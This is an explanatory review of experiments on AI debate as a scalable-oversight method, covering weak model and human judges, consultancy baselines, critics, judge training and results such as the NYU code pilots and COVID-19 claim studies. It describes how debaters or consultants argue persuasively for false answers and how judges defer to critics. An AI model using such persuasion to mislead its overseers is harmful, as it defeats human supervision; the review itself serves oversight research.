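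The comparison with direct question answering was much less favourable to debate. Kenton and colleagues published the accuracies as charts and described the differences in words. The table shows how each judge did after a debate compared with when it answered alone.

| Judge | Hidden text | Text, nothing hidden | Images, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
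| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

GPT-3.5's gain is the only statistically significant one on any task where the judge sees the whole question. It is fragile because Kenton and colleagues compared four judges on these text questions, and a common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. Google DeepMind researchers later summarised the result in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) as no significant advantage for debate over asking the weak judge directly.

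Even on tasks with hidden texts, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did better when it could read the text itself than with debate or any other method tested. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, said this challenged expectations, because the theory suggests a debate should be about as good as giving the judge all the information.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate. They also give little weight to Gemini Pro 1.5's results on text questions with nothing hidden, because the judge was the same model as the debaters rather than a weaker one. The other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, gained a little or nothing. Carro and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with debate working best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. The evidence for this idea is weak, since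 it comes from two judges, only one of which improved significantly.

The pattern also doesn't fit Irving and Askell's guess that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability, because the most capable judge became less accurate. One reason may be that Gemini Pro 1.5 could answer 84% of these text questions correctly by itself, so arguments for the wrong answer could overturn many correct judgments, while arguments for the right answer could correct only a few mistakes.

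### When the stronger model is wrong

To compare debate with open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues sorted the existing debates by which answer Gemini Pro 1.5 would have chosen on its own. They called this arrangement open debate. The protagonist was the debater defending Gemini's choice, and the opponent defended the other answer.

In open consultancy, judges mostly accepted the consultant's answer, so they were highly accurate when it was right and did badly when it was wrong. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate when the protagonist was right, but much better at rejecting its answer when it was wrong.

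This did not make the judges more accurate overall. On text questions with nothing hidden, the protagonist was right 84% of the time. To break even, judges must gain 5.25 percentage points of accuracy when the protagonist is wrong for each point they lose when it is right (0.84 ÷ 0.16). With hidden texts, the protagonist was right 88% of the time, so they must gain more than seven. Judges were in fact more accurate with open consultancy when texts were hidden. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either protocol, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

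Kenton and colleagues argue that noticing the stronger model's mistakes may matter most for training. Open debate did better by that standard, but a developer would also have to consider how often judges wrongly rejected good answers.

The two-answer format made the mistakes easier to catch because whenever the protagonist was wrong, its opponent had the right answer to defend. On real tasks, however, both models may be wrong.

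Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. In one version, two copies of a model each proposed a solution, and a weaker judge could accept both, either or neither. On programming tasks where both of GPT-5-mini's solutions were wrong, the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the right verdict 11% of the time after debates and 62% of the time after two separate consultancies, in which each copy defended its solution without an opponent. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

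They also tried a version with one proposer and a critic, and a second pair of models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Across 16 comparisons, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, equally well in 4 and better in 1. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions, without any arguments, were at least as accurate in nearly every case. Judges therefore did better than when answering alone because they saw a stronger model's solution. This result is more discouraging than Kenton and colleagues', though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later reported that some judges gain from a critic.

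### Stronger debaters made little difference

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether more skilled debaters led to more accurate verdicts. They used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose among four drafts. They rated the debaters using 512 debates among the five, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the main judge.

When texts were hidden from the judge, it reached more accurate verdicts with higher-rated debaters. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy barely changed. All five debaters won more often when they had the right answer, but unlike in Khan and colleagues' experiment, this advantage did not clearly grow with their skill. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge paid less attention to the debaters when it did not depend on them for information.

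The test also had limits. Each debater gave only an opening speech, so a stronger debater could not expose a false step in the other's argument. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its abilities would suggest, possibly because they preferred speeches from their own family of models.

Other changes to the main experiment did not help either. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three. Letting the second debater see the first one's speech before replying had no significant effect, and neither did giving the judge six worked examples. Choosing among four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but did not clearly improve the verdicts. When judges reasoned in writing before answering, their accuracy stayed the same or fell. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning.

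### Non-programmers judging code

Kenton and colleagues used weak models as stand-ins for people. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt by a New York University group to test whether people could judge debates on a subject they knew nothing about. The group recruited five people with no programming experience who had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues, and ran two small pilots.

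The judge saw a short Python program, an input, and two possible outputs, one correct and one that GPT-4 had invented to seem plausible. In debate, two models each defended one of the outputs. In consultancy, a single model defended an output chosen at random. The judge could question the models and search the web.

One program in the first pilot took two numbers, 8 and 3. It found the remainder of the first number divided by the second, wrote it at the front of the result, subtracted 3 from the first number, and repeated this until the first number was no longer positive. The first number goes from 8 to 5 to 2, with a remainder of 2 each time, so the output is 222. The wrong answer was 22, which is 8 in base 3. The program looks like one that converts numbers to another base, except that it subtracts where a converter would divide. Both wrong verdicts in that pilot's debates were about this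 question.

The first pilot used GPT-4-Turbo and easy programs, and the second used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and harder programs. In each pilot, all five judges took part in two debates and two consultancies, covering the same four questions.

| | Pilot 1: debate | Pilot 1: consultancy | Pilot 2: debate | Pilot 2: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
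| Average probability given to the right answer | 75.5% | 82% | 65.5% | 70% |
| Average number of turns | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Average number of searches | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Across both pilots, judges made four mistakes in 20 debates and one in 20 consultancies. If the protocols were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time, so the results can't show that consultancy is better. They did, however, reveal a problem with the experiment.

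The group had included consultancy partly to check whether the models could deceive the judges. If a lone adviser can't convince a non-programmer of a false answer, the experiment doesn't resemble supervising a system that can deceive its supervisor. In the first pilot, none of the judges believed a consultant who defended a false answer. One program counted the sentences that begin with "I". Its input was "Hello world", so the output was 0. A consultant defending 1 argued that the input met the condition "through a unique, conceptual logic". The judge noticed that it kept using words such as "metaphorically" and gave no evidence. In a debate about another program, a debater admitted that its own answer was implausible.

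The second pilot was meant to produce more convincing lies. The group gave each model a step-by-step record of the program's values as it ran, and had another copy of Claude alter the record to support the false answer. Claude refused to take part if the instructions hinted that it should mislead anyone, so the group had to remove those hints. Even then, on easy programs it often refused or switched to defending the right answer. It was more willing to defend the wrong answer on hard programs, but models defending the right answer also made many more mistakes on them. Judges were on average 87.5% sure of the right answer when the consultant argued against it, and only 65.6% sure when the consultant argued for it. These averages imply that only two of the pilot's ten consultants defended a false answer.

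The judges also made little use of the web search. Some searched for a single variable name, not realising that the programmer had made it up. This worried the group, because a skilled liar could invent rules for Python that a judge with no outside source could not refute. A reader of the report suggested that judges ask both models what to search for.

The group dropped the project in this form but did not count it as evidence against debate. That is fair, since the judges already saw through nearly every lie. For the same reason, the pilots provide almost no evidence about how non-experts would cope with a competent deceiver. The group thought the next attempt would need models trained to argue persuasively for false answers, or at least models without the usual training in honesty.

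### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges were better at answering questions than at judging debates. Developers train models on large numbers of questions and answers, and choose their training methods by how well the models score on question-answering tests. Few models have been trained much on weighing two opposing arguments.

Some of the failed debates support this explanation. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly even though nothing was hidden from it. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 about common misconceptions failed for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer. Shah and colleagues likewise thought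 that the debaters' arguments were quite good and that the judges were the main problem.

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports a direct test of this explanation. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and each had its options cut to the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. One version of each judge learned from 500 debates with the correct verdicts, while a baseline version learned from the same questions and answers without the debates. Both versions were then tested on 1,000 other questions.

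| Who debated | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Two copies of the judge's original model | 69.8% | 77.7% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o | 73.2% | 79.3% |
| Two copies of GPT-4o, choosing among four drafts | 75.2% | 79.8% |

With training, both judges gained about six percentage points from debates between stronger models. Untrained GPT-3.5 never did better than the baseline, whichever model debated. This is good evidence that a judge's lack of practice can hide a benefit from debate.

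It is less clear why the trained judges improved. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from debates between copies of itself, so it seems to have needed the stronger debaters. But GPT-4o mini got most of its gain from debates between copies of itself, even though those copies had no extra knowledge. The debaters reasoned in writing before they replied, while the baseline judge had been trained only to give an answer, so the extra reasoning may account for part of the improvement. The experiment had no consultancy condition to test whether a single adviser would have helped as much.

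Training judges did not always work. Judges that learned from debates between models of varying skill did not improve, perhaps because they had learned to ignore the arguments. Training also requires questions with known answers, and the judge's skill would have to carry over to questions without them.

### Untrained debaters and easy questions

The debaters had not practised either, because Kenton and colleagues instructed existing models to debate. The models' honesty training may also have made them poor liars, as it did in the code debates.

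Training might not improve the results, since practice would make debaters better at defending false answers as well as true ones. Kenton and colleagues had used the choice among four drafts as an easy substitute for training. It did not improve the verdicts, which they considered a mildly negative sign. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has since reported on debaters trained against a weaker judge.

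Another objection is that many of the questions were too easy. In each of the first datasets without hidden text that Khan and colleagues tried, judges could already answer more than 70% of the questions correctly. Carro and colleagues think debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges would have to change their minds.

Easy questions can explain a small gain, but not why some judges became less accurate. Harder questions also cause problems, as Khan and colleagues' science trials and the second code pilot showed. But each new generation of models can answer more questions that an older model or a layperson can't, so suitable questions should become easier to find.

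## When a weaker model judge gains from a critic

Kenton and colleagues compared only four judges, too few to tell how much weaker than the debaters a judge can be before debate stops helping. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested thirteen models, from a small version of Llama 3 to GPT-4o, both as judges and as debaters.

Engels and colleagues treated each debate as a game that the judge wins by picking the right answer and otherwise loses to the debaters. They gave each model two Elo ratings, one for judging and one for debating, on the scale that Khan and colleagues had used. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

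The debaters argued for assigned sides over three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, BoolQ, QuALITY and PrOntoQA. Models with higher general ratings were better judges on every dataset except BoolQ, where general ability made little difference. Debating ratings stayed roughly level as general ability rose, so more capable models were no better at getting the judge to choose wrongly. Engels and colleagues found this promising because it suggests that a good judge might cope even with very persuasive debaters.

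The ratings measure how often the judge was right after a debate, not how much the debate added. A more capable judge would also answer more of these questions correctly by itself. On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts. If that held here, debating ratings would fall as debaters got stronger, but Engels and colleagues could easily have missed such a trend with only 20 questions per dataset.

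They also estimated how often supervision would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general rating, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. The supervision can happen in steps, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed 64% of the time. With the best number of steps, debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. The other three games they studied, which include finding a hidden flaw in a program, would succeed between 9% and 14% of the time.

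Debate scores far higher than the other games mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. At 51.7%, the judge is barely better than chance. That figure is also an extrapolation, since the thirteen models span only 274 points. Debating ratings hardly change with general ability, so the fall in success as the gap widens must come mostly from weaker judges rather than stronger debaters.

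### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to measuring what debate adds for a given judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), later extended the same experiments to mathematics.

One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Neither the proposer nor the critic has to defend something it thinks is false. The baseline is open consultancy with the same proposer.

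The judge can see the whole problem. The code tasks are 976 competition programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests. The logic tasks are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

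The scores for consultancy and debate are macro-F1.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone: debater / judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 0.77 | 0.91 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
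| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three judges a great deal. It produced no detectable gain for two others, but the experiment could only reliably detect gains of at least about three to five points.

The critic helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates. For Opus 4.5 the figures were 27.7% and 18.5%, and for the larger Qwen judge on code they were 16.0% and 8.7%.

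On the logic puzzles, hearing only the proposer's explanation made the judge, Opus 4.5, more likely to approve both right and wrong solutions. With no explanation, it rejected a right solution on 21.0% of the puzzles and approved a wrong one on 16.0%. With the proposer's explanation, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5%, but wrongful approvals rose to 27.7%. Adding a critic removed most of the increase in wrongful approvals and preserved the drop in wrongful rejections.

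### Why the same researchers had found the opposite

Three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had reported that debate mostly did worse than consultancy. Part of their evidence came from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Judges approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, versus 30% when they saw only the solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes this result to errors in the dataset.

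An audit flagged at least one flaw in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One task asks for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved them, so its verdict counted as a mistake. A critic can also win by correctly pointing out that a sensible program will fail a faulty test.

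This plausibly explains the programming results, but not the results on the ARC-AGI puzzles in the earlier experiments, where each answer is an exact grid. The later study also used different models, so the faulty tests were not the only thing that changed.

### Whether the critic knows better

Elasky and colleagues looked for differences between the three judges that gained from a critic and the two that did not. Their first condition for a gain is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They call the difference in this ability the critic–judge gap, and measure the judge's ability by showing it the solution without any arguments. The critics' scores below are calculated from the published shares of solutions that each critic rightly or wrongly endorsed.

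| Debaters and judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate raised the judge to about the critic's level in the first three rows. In the last two, the critic had no advantage over the judge.

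All the debating models found checking easier than solving, with 60–74% of problems solved and 76–91% of solutions classified correctly, but this was not enough for the judge to gain from a critic. The judge's own ability to solve the problems doesn't explain the difference in gains either. Gemini 3 Flash solved one logic puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and gained almost nothing.

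Before relying on debate, a developer could test for this condition by checking whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge on a small sample of tasks with known answers. The test is sensible and takes little effort, but it needs an answer key, which developers will lack on the tasks they most want debate for. The gap between critic and judge on easy tasks may also differ from the gap on hard ones.

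### Whether the judge checks

The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's objection instead of taking it on trust and summarising it. Two programming problems show the difference.

The first problem gives two numbers, n and s. The program must build a tree of n points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s, or answer "No" if there is no such tree. A point's subtree is the point and everything below it. The sum is smallest when one point is at the top and all the others are directly beneath it. The top point's subtree then has size n and each of the other n − 1 has size 1, so the sum is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only when it was less than n, so it tried to build impossible trees when s was from n to 2n − 2.

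Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, found no error and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge confirmed this with its own derivation, then tried n = 3 and s = 3. It rejected the program because the program built a star whose subtree sizes add up to 5 instead of 3. The critic's opening assessment had also traced n = 2 and s = 2 and wrongly marked the program's tree as right, although the smallest sum for two points is 3.

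In the second problem, the input is a single number n, and the right output for n = 0 is 1. The program sets m to 1, doubles m while it is less than n, and prints 4m. When n is 0, it never doubles m, so it prints 4. The critic, gpt-oss-120B, wrote that the program failed at n = 0, but wrongly predicted an output of 0. The judge replied with a table of test cases, where it wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for n = 0 and would print 1. It approved the program with 99% confidence.

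The researchers had Claude Opus answer a fixed set of questions about samples of the judges' reasoning to measure how common each kind of behaviour was. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that gained from debate had done some checking of their own in 88% to 100% of full consultancies and debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. The critic seems to have encouraged these two judges to weigh up opinions instead of tracing the code. No person had checked Claude's labels, but labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain gpt-oss-20B's 51-point drop.

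Elasky and colleagues later published figures that fit less well with this second condition. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of solutions of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably doing little more than "rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to verify the solution itself. The same judge had shown checking in 98% of its correct verdicts.

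Critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would struggle anyway, so part of the drop is not due to deference. A judge that copied the critic would also score 1 when the critic was right and 0 when it was wrong. Still, a judge can write out a long verification and then reach whatever answer the critic suggested. These figures support the first condition much better than the second. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show what would happen with a well-informed critic and a judge that never checks.

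### A better judge leaves less to gain

The researchers also had Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the speeches, judge the same transcripts in place of the larger Qwen judge. They tested it with the original instructions and with the simpler ones that had roughly halved debate's advantage for the smaller judge.

| Judge | Gain from debate, original instructions | Gain from debate, simpler instructions |
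|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored between 0.83 and 0.85 in all four cases. Its advantage over consultancy shrank because consultancy's score rose from 0.69 to as much as 0.82, so the critic added little once the judge was equally capable.

Simpler instructions were tried because the original ones told the judge to check independently, and when it did, it sometimes made mistakes and invented bugs. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that the program worked. The judge overruled them, claiming that one line would overwrite the end of a list, although the line before it prevents that. It then traced one of the examples twice and got two different wrong outputs.

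Critics also invented problems in correct solutions, at most 1.7% of the time on the logic puzzles but 3.0% to 10.7% of the time on code. The researchers suggest that an invented rule is easy to refute with a puzzle's worked examples, while a false account of what a program does can look convincing to anyone who isn't running it.

### One message from the critic

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. The researchers compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening assessment. The three judges that gained reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of problems, and neither version was significantly better.

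That matches the earlier experiments by Khan, Kenton, Arnesen and their colleagues, in which extra rounds also added little. A full debate between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost more, at about $0.49 per puzzle compared with $0.13 for the short version. With Claude Opus, the full debate cost $1.55 and the short version $0.76.

Elasky and colleagues limit the conclusion to debates between models that had not been trained to debate. Training might teach debaters to use later rounds better, or to avoid bad arguments because an opponent can reply. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters narrow a large dispute to something small enough for the judge to settle. Here the critic could usually do that in one step, by naming an input or a cell of the grid. A dispute over a long research plan might not have any single detail that settles it.

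### Mathematics, and a second baseline

Elasky and colleagues at first left out mathematics because, in trial debates, models often reached the right final number through faulty reasoning, so a critic that exposed a bad step could be arguing against a correct answer. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, they collected olympiad problems from the preceding few months, but the models still reached right answers through nonsensical steps.

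In June 2026 they added mathematics after all, using this collection and two other sets of olympiad-style problems. They had corrected many of the answers in one of those sets themselves. The judge again only had to say whether the final answer was right.

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
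| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairings as successes, which brings the total to five out of eight. Debate did beat consultancy in those two pairings, but consultancy was a poor baseline because listening to the proposer defend its answer made all three judges worse. A developer would not choose consultancy if showing the judge the solution alone gave better labels. Compared with showing the solution alone, full debate gained about five points for the larger Qwen pair, gained nothing for gpt-oss, and lost five points for the smaller Qwen pair.

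The three gains on code and logic are more secure in this respect. They were 15 to 19 points over the solution alone, which is nearly as large as the gains over consultancy, or larger.

### Debate or assisted grading

Julian Michael, whose own experiments had assigned debaters their sides, objected in a comment that this sounded more like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help, than adversarial debate. Michael argued that, for scalable oversight, researchers need to know what happens when a debater tries to win with a false answer. Michael also asked for plain accuracy figures, since a judge can score higher on macro-F1 just by giving more balanced verdicts.

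The second point turned out not to matter much. On code, debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus. The gains in mathematics were smaller, at 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss. All five gains were statistically significant, as were the gains in Youden's J.

The researchers acknowledged that their debate was not adversarial. For the code debates, they described the task as a collaborative review that both debaters could win, and told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution. A critic lost if it objected to a solution that the judge found correct. They plan to train models in both this form and the zero-sum form. In the collaborative version, two debaters who agree would receive no reward, and both would be penalised if the solution turned out to be wrong.

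One argument for the collaborative form is that debate rewards models for persuading the judge even when this doesn't help the judge find the truth, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. A critic that doesn't have to disagree has less reason to make things up. But the experiment covers only honest mistakes. The proposer was not told to mislead, and another copy of the same model could often spot its errors. A model trying to get a flawed program accepted would hide the flaw where the judge and critic were least likely to look, and a critic with the same aim could simply agree.

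A reader also pointed out that the critic and the judge in every pairing came from the same family of models. Such models may understand each other's arguments unusually well, which would make debate look more effective than it is, or share the same blind spots, which would make it less effective. The researchers expected the second effect to be stronger and said they would test critics from other families.

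### A judge that could check a few facts

A small 2026 experiment in a hidden-text setting found that a little checking of debaters' claims made judges' verdicts worse. If judges need to check those claims, one would expect a way to do so to help.

The debates concerned three invented worlds, each with a page-long description of its countries, their politics and their history. One of the 106 questions was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economic position. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had the description and argued for assigned answers over three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, did not have the description. It could, however, pick statements from the debate and ask another copy of the larger model, which had the description, whether the description supported them.

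| Questions the judge could ask | Wrong verdicts, 70B judge | Wrong verdicts, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the 20-question test, which used 39. One or two questions raised the larger judge's error rate more than fourfold.

About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer from the fact-checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not say whether it was disputed, so the fact-checker should have answered that the text did not address the point. It answered "no" instead, and the judge turned against the honest debater. A better fact-checker would prevent many of these errors.

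It would not prevent the mistake behind about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. That judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that the text supported it, and took this as a reason to accept the whole argument. In the tree problem, by contrast, the critic had led the judge to the one fact that decided the verdict. A judge with only one or two questions has to find that fact without such help, while the dishonest debater has a strong incentive to point it to a different fact.

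The result may depend on how easy the debates were to judge. The larger judge was right 98% of the time without checking anything, so new information could mislead it in far more cases than it could correct. The experiment had no condition without a debate, so it is unclear whether the judge did this well because the debaters informed it or because the wrong answers were less plausible.

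## Whether debate corrects what judges already believe

Judges in the hidden-text experiments had no opinion about the stories beforehand. Someone supervising a real system will often already have an opinion, and it may be wrong. A few studies have therefore asked judges for their answer before and after the arguments, and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

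### Beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The 121 claims they judged came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Even someone who rightly believes that masks work might misjudge it.

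Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned side. The models could cite web pages, including misinformation the researchers had collected to support the false side. Judges saw the citations but had no access to the sources. There were 448 completed sessions of each kind.

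| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Rahman and colleagues summarise the benefit of debate as its lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Both groups improved on their first answers by seven points after a debate. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Neither debate's lead among sceptics (p = 0.2) nor the difference between the two groups' leads (p = 0.13) is statistically significant.

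When a lone AI consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Sceptics may have resisted more because people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI adviser, but the experiment did not test this.

Debate's overall lead of ten points is probably too high. The consultancies all came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had more practice as a result and were probably more careful. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancies, but first answers don't measure how well someone weighs arguments.

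### Ten little-known topics

In the study that Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so practice with one could not affect how they judged the other. The 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, including bioprinting, mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, but did not have experts check them.

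One pair of statements concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it supported exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable. Before seeing these statements, participants said whether they thought humans had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly at the speed of sound or faster. Roughly half the participants in each condition held the wrong general belief about their topic.

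Participants then chose between the two statements, read three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debate about supersonic flights, one debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976 and that the aviation regulator had prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973. The other had to argue as if no such aircraft existed, and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which account was more believable.

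Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 participants in the main debate condition (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy does not.

That conclusion rests on comparing each group's accuracy before and after. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy is not clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18). The paper reports no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. At the end, 53 of 92 people were right in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare proportions, gives p ≈ 0.28, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing how much the two groups changed gives p ≈ 0.03, but this comparison favours the group that started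 lower.

Participants in two other conditions also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other judges, so their answers can be added to the data. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the published sixteen, but it starts from almost 50% and is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Debate's lead over consultancy is still not significant (p ≈ 0.1), partly because so few people took part in consultancy.

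### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

A higher score after a debate can mean that judges corrected their mistakes or kept their correct answers. Readers can use the published counts to tell these apart.

| Study and protocol | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
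| Carro and colleagues, debate (all three groups) | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct a larger share of judges' wrong answers than consultancy in either study. It did better only because judges abandoned fewer right answers. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer speaks unopposed and can mislead judges who were right, but in a debate someone always defends the right answer too. Judges would also have this protection if they heard two consultants argue separately for opposite answers, as in Arnesen and colleagues' baselines, but neither study tried that.

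Firm beliefs were harder to change. In the COVID-19 debates, judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. In the main debate condition of the 2026 study, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among people whose general belief was wrong, so most still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

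In the 2026 study, consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without raising their accuracy. In the main debate condition, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates and worse after consultancies.

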